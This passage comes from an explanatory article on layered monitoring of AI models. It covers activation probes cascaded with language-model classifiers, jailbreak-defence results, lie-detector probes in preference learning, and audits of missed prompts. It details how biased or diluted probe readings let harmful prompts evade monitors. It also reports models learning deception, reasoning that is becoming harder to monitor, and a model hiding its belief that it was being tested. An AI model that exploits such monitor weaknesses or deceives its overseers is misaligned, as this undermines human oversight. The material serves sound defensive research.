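Independence is a strong assumption. If the probe also misses every prompt that the second monitor misses, the pair catches 90%, the same as the second monitor alone. The table compares the two extremes, with each monitor flagging 1% of benign prompts before the distortion.

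| Arrangement | Errors | Detection, probe at 75% | Detection, probe at 54% | FPR before distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Independent | 67.5% | 48.6% | 0.01% |
| Cascade | Shared | 75% | 54% | 1% |
| Parallel | Independent | 97.5% | 95.4% | 1.99% |
| Parallel | Shared | 90% | 90% | 1% |

Running two monitors in parallel nearly doubles the false positive rate when their false alarms fall on different prompts. To keep the total at 1%, an operator has to set each monitor's rate to about 0.5%. Under the bell-curve assumption, this lowers the probe's detection rate from 75% to 66% and the second monitor's from 90% to 85%. If the monitors' misses are independent, the pair still catches 95% of attacks. But if the probe misses every attack the second monitor misses, and their false alarms still differ, the pair catches only 85%. The operator would then do better to drop the probe, since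 the second monitor alone catches 90% at a 1% false positive rate.

The other cost is computing. A parallel arrangement runs the expensive monitor on all traffic, which is what operators adopted probes to avoid.

### A looser threshold for the first stage

A prompt that the first stage of a cascade flags by mistake uses some computation but doesn't inconvenience a user, so the operator can tolerate many more of these mistakes. If the probe in the example flags 5% of benign prompts instead of 1%, it catches 91% of harmful ones before the 20% shrinkage and 83% after it. The share that the whole cascade catches then falls from 82% to 74%, a loss of 8 points instead of 19. But the second monitor has to read about 50,000 benign prompts out of every million, instead of 10,000.

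*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests probes that read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those seeking medical advice. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, so neither would be much use alone. The researchers suggest running the probe at a 20–40% false positive rate instead, where it catches far more, and passing what it flags to a stronger monitor. The probe uses roughly a millionth as much compute as the larger language models they compared it with.

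### Sending on only the uncertain cases

A cascade can also rely on the probe alone when its score is clearly high or clearly low, and send the remaining cases to a second monitor. The high-stakes study tested this by sending on the cases with probe scores closest to the median and averaging the two monitors' scores for them. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama as the second monitor, a cascade that sent on 40% of cases ranked cases as well as running the Llama on all of them. Across the stronger monitors, the researchers report equal performance with a third to a half of the compute.

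A weak second monitor could help too, which suggests that it made different errors from the probe. But averaging the probe's scores with those of a prompted 1-billion-parameter Gemma model gave much worse results than using the probe alone.

The researchers don't recommend selecting cases around the median in deployment. One reason to avoid it is that the median would no longer lie near the boundary between the classes. It did in their tests because half of the cases were high-stakes, but almost all live traffic is harmless, so the median there is the score of an ordinary harmless prompt. In the bell-curve example, only about one in a thousand prompts in the tenth of traffic closest to the median would be harmful. The researchers chose the median because their probes' probabilities were unreliable. Compared with the GPT-4o labels, the probes mostly understated the stakes, so a band around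 a probability of 0.5 would have been in the wrong place.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's reading r:

- harmless if r ≤ t₀
- the language model decides if t₀ < r < t₁
- harmful if r ≥ t₁

The language model reviews only prompts with probe readings between t₀ and t₁, so it can't correct the probe's errors outside that range. If t₀ is 1 in the bell-curve example, the probe dismisses 2.3% of harmful prompts without review. If every reading falls by 0.5, it dismisses 6.7%. An upward shift pushes more harmless prompts above t₁, where the probe flags them without review.

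The second monitor in the main test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe was the design that averages within ten-token windows and takes the highest average. Their separate error rates show why combining them could help.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
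| False alarms, harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed, attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash was better on the attacks that the probe missed most often, while the probe raised fewer false alarms on security questions. The rates don't show how often both failed on the same prompt. If their errors on the rewritten attacks were independent, 8.8% of those attacks would get past both, but the figure would be 20.7% if the probe also missed every attack that Flash missed.

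Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. It was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash. Using the probe for most cases and deferring about 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either model alone. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Deferring more cases than the optimum raised the error again, because wrong answers from Flash then replaced correct ones from the probe. The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

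### Spending more computation on the same activations

The second stage need not be another language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that capture how the entries of an activation act together:

s = b + w · z + Σₖ Σⱼ λₖⱼ (uₖⱼ · z)ᵏ,  for k = 2 to 5

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, and training fits the vectors uₖⱼ and their weights λₖⱼ one power at a time. In use, the monitor computes the linear part first. If the resulting probability of harm is below a cutoff τ or above 1 − τ, it stops. Otherwise it adds the squared terms and checks again, repeating this for each higher power up to the fifth.

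On one Gemma model, stopping early often did as well as computing every term, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. But the gain from the extra terms was small. Oldfield and colleagues found that, across four models, the full version beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

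This design offers little protection against a biased reading. Every stage uses the same averaged activation, so if padding has diluted a harmful passage, the later terms use the diluted version. Rescaling the readings can also cause errors because the cutoffs are fixed. With τ at 0.1, the monitor stops when the reading is below about −2.2. A harmful prompt that reads −2 is evaluated further, but if every reading grows in magnitude by 20%, it reads −2.4 and passes as harmless.

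### Anthropic's screening probe

Cunningham and colleagues tested a series of defences against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. They replaced these with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each response together with its prompt. They then put a smaller language model in front of such a classifier, and finally replaced the smaller model with a linear probe.

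Paid testers tried to break each system. The table counts the attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, earliest system = 100 | Serious attacks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
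| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small model read all traffic, passed on only a tenth of it, and accounted for about 77% of the compute. The probe removes nearly all of that compute. In a month of tests on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused roughly one in 110 of those.

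The improvement in robustness is less certain. If the last system were exactly as easy to break as the third, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. The result is still evidence against a large hidden loss from the probe, because the testers attacked the whole system and could have succeeded by getting past its first stage.

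Cunningham and colleagues also compared the monitors' scores on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. Two external classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly to each other than the probe and an external classifier did. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores. These results are the best evidence here that a probe and a text classifier make partly different errors, although a correlation over all attempts doesn't measure how often both miss the same one.

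For exchanges that reach the second stage, the production system combines the two readings:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

A biased probe can therefore weaken monitoring in two ways. If bias lowers its readings by 2, fewer attacks reach the classifier, and the final score of those that do is 1.1 lower for the same classifier reading. The classifier's reading would have to be 2.4 higher to make up the difference.

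The operator can detect some bias in the first monitor by tracking the share of traffic sent to the second. If benign readings fell by 0.3 standard deviations, that share would drop from 5.5% to about 2.9%, which is easy to see on a large service. The share would hardly change if only the harmful readings fell.

### Using a lie detector to assign reviewers

Developers can also use a probe to choose who labels a model's training data. In preference learning, a labeller picks the better of two responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. If the labeller believes a lie and picks it, training teaches the model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) tests a remedy called SOLiD, in which a linear probe scores each response for deception. Responses that score above a threshold go to an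 expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that is easier to fool.

The researchers, at the safety organisation FAR.AI, set the threshold to catch a chosen share of deceptive responses, so bias in the readings shows up mainly as false positives. At a 90% detection rate, a probe trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on two other deception datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. If there were 50,000 honest responses, the trusted labeller would have to check 150 at the lowest of these rates. At the highest, the labeller would have to check 33,500, and most of the labelling work saved by the probe would be lost.

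A variant of this method gives flagged responses a negative reward and needs no trusted labeller during training. It worked about as well as the original method when false positives were rare. With a mismatched probe, it would penalize the model for honest answers that the probe wrongly flagged.

A threshold that is too high does more lasting damage than a missed alarm in deployment, because the cheap labeller may reward the lies that the probe misses, and the model then learns to tell more of them. The results are consistent with this. At a threshold that caught 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data, undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. These figures may be shares of all responses or only of deceptive ones, but either way the probe must have missed at least 14% of the larger model's lies, compared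 with 1% in the data used to set the threshold.

The decline with size is encouraging, but the test was artificial. The conversation always contained enough information to identify the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a monitor reading the text would have outperformed the probe.

### Auditing what the probe lets through

An operator can measure the misses of a cascade's first stage by sending a random sample of unflagged prompts to the second monitor anyway. If N prompts went unflagged and a sample of n contains k harmful ones, then

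estimated misses = k × N / n

In the earlier example of a service that receives 100 harmful prompts a day, the probe misses 25, which are spread among about 990,000 unflagged prompts. Estimating the number of missed prompts to within half its value, with about 95% confidence, requires a sample that contains around 16 of them, or roughly 630,000 unflagged prompts. If one prompt in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, a sample of about 6,300 would be enough.

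Detecting a change is almost as demanding. If the probe's detection rate fell from 75% to 54%, daily misses would rise from 25 to 46. An operator who already knew the normal number of misses would need a sample of about half a million unflagged prompts to have an 80% chance of noticing. An audit of 1% of unflagged traffic would take 50 days to collect that sample. By then, the probe would have missed about 1,000 more harmful prompts than usual.

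Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is much more efficient. In the bell-curve example, the readings within one standard deviation below the threshold include 20 of the 25 missed prompts but only 8% of the traffic. An audit of that range would need to review about 65,000 prompts to find 16 harmful ones. Each harmful prompt found must then be weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so a prompt from traffic sampled at 10% counts as ten. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest readings, because a badly distorted probe may put harmful prompts there.

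The second monitor's errors also affect the audit. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 500 harmless prompts in a sample of half a million, and people would have to separate them from the dozen harmful ones it flagged. Its misses are harder to correct. If it detects 90% of harmful prompts and its errors are independent of the probe's, an audit of all the unflagged traffic would find 22 or 23 of the probe's 25 misses. If the probe also missed every harmful prompt that the second monitor misses, the audit would find only 15, and the operator would estimate the probe's detection rate at 83% instead of 75%. Human reviewers therefore need to read part of the sample without knowing how either monitor classified it.

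### Translating activations into text

Text classifiers and probes can make different errors because classifiers read text and probes read activations, but that helps only while the text reveals what the model is doing. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second monitor that reads such reasoning may get worse just as operators come to rely on it. Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly.

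The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate activations into words so that people can inspect them. They use two copies of the monitored model. One learns to describe an activation in text, and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

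Such a description isn't tied to one direction chosen in advance, so it could reveal something that a probe with a poorly fitting direction misses. But it is still based on the same activations, and training rewards descriptions for how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from them, not directly for being true.
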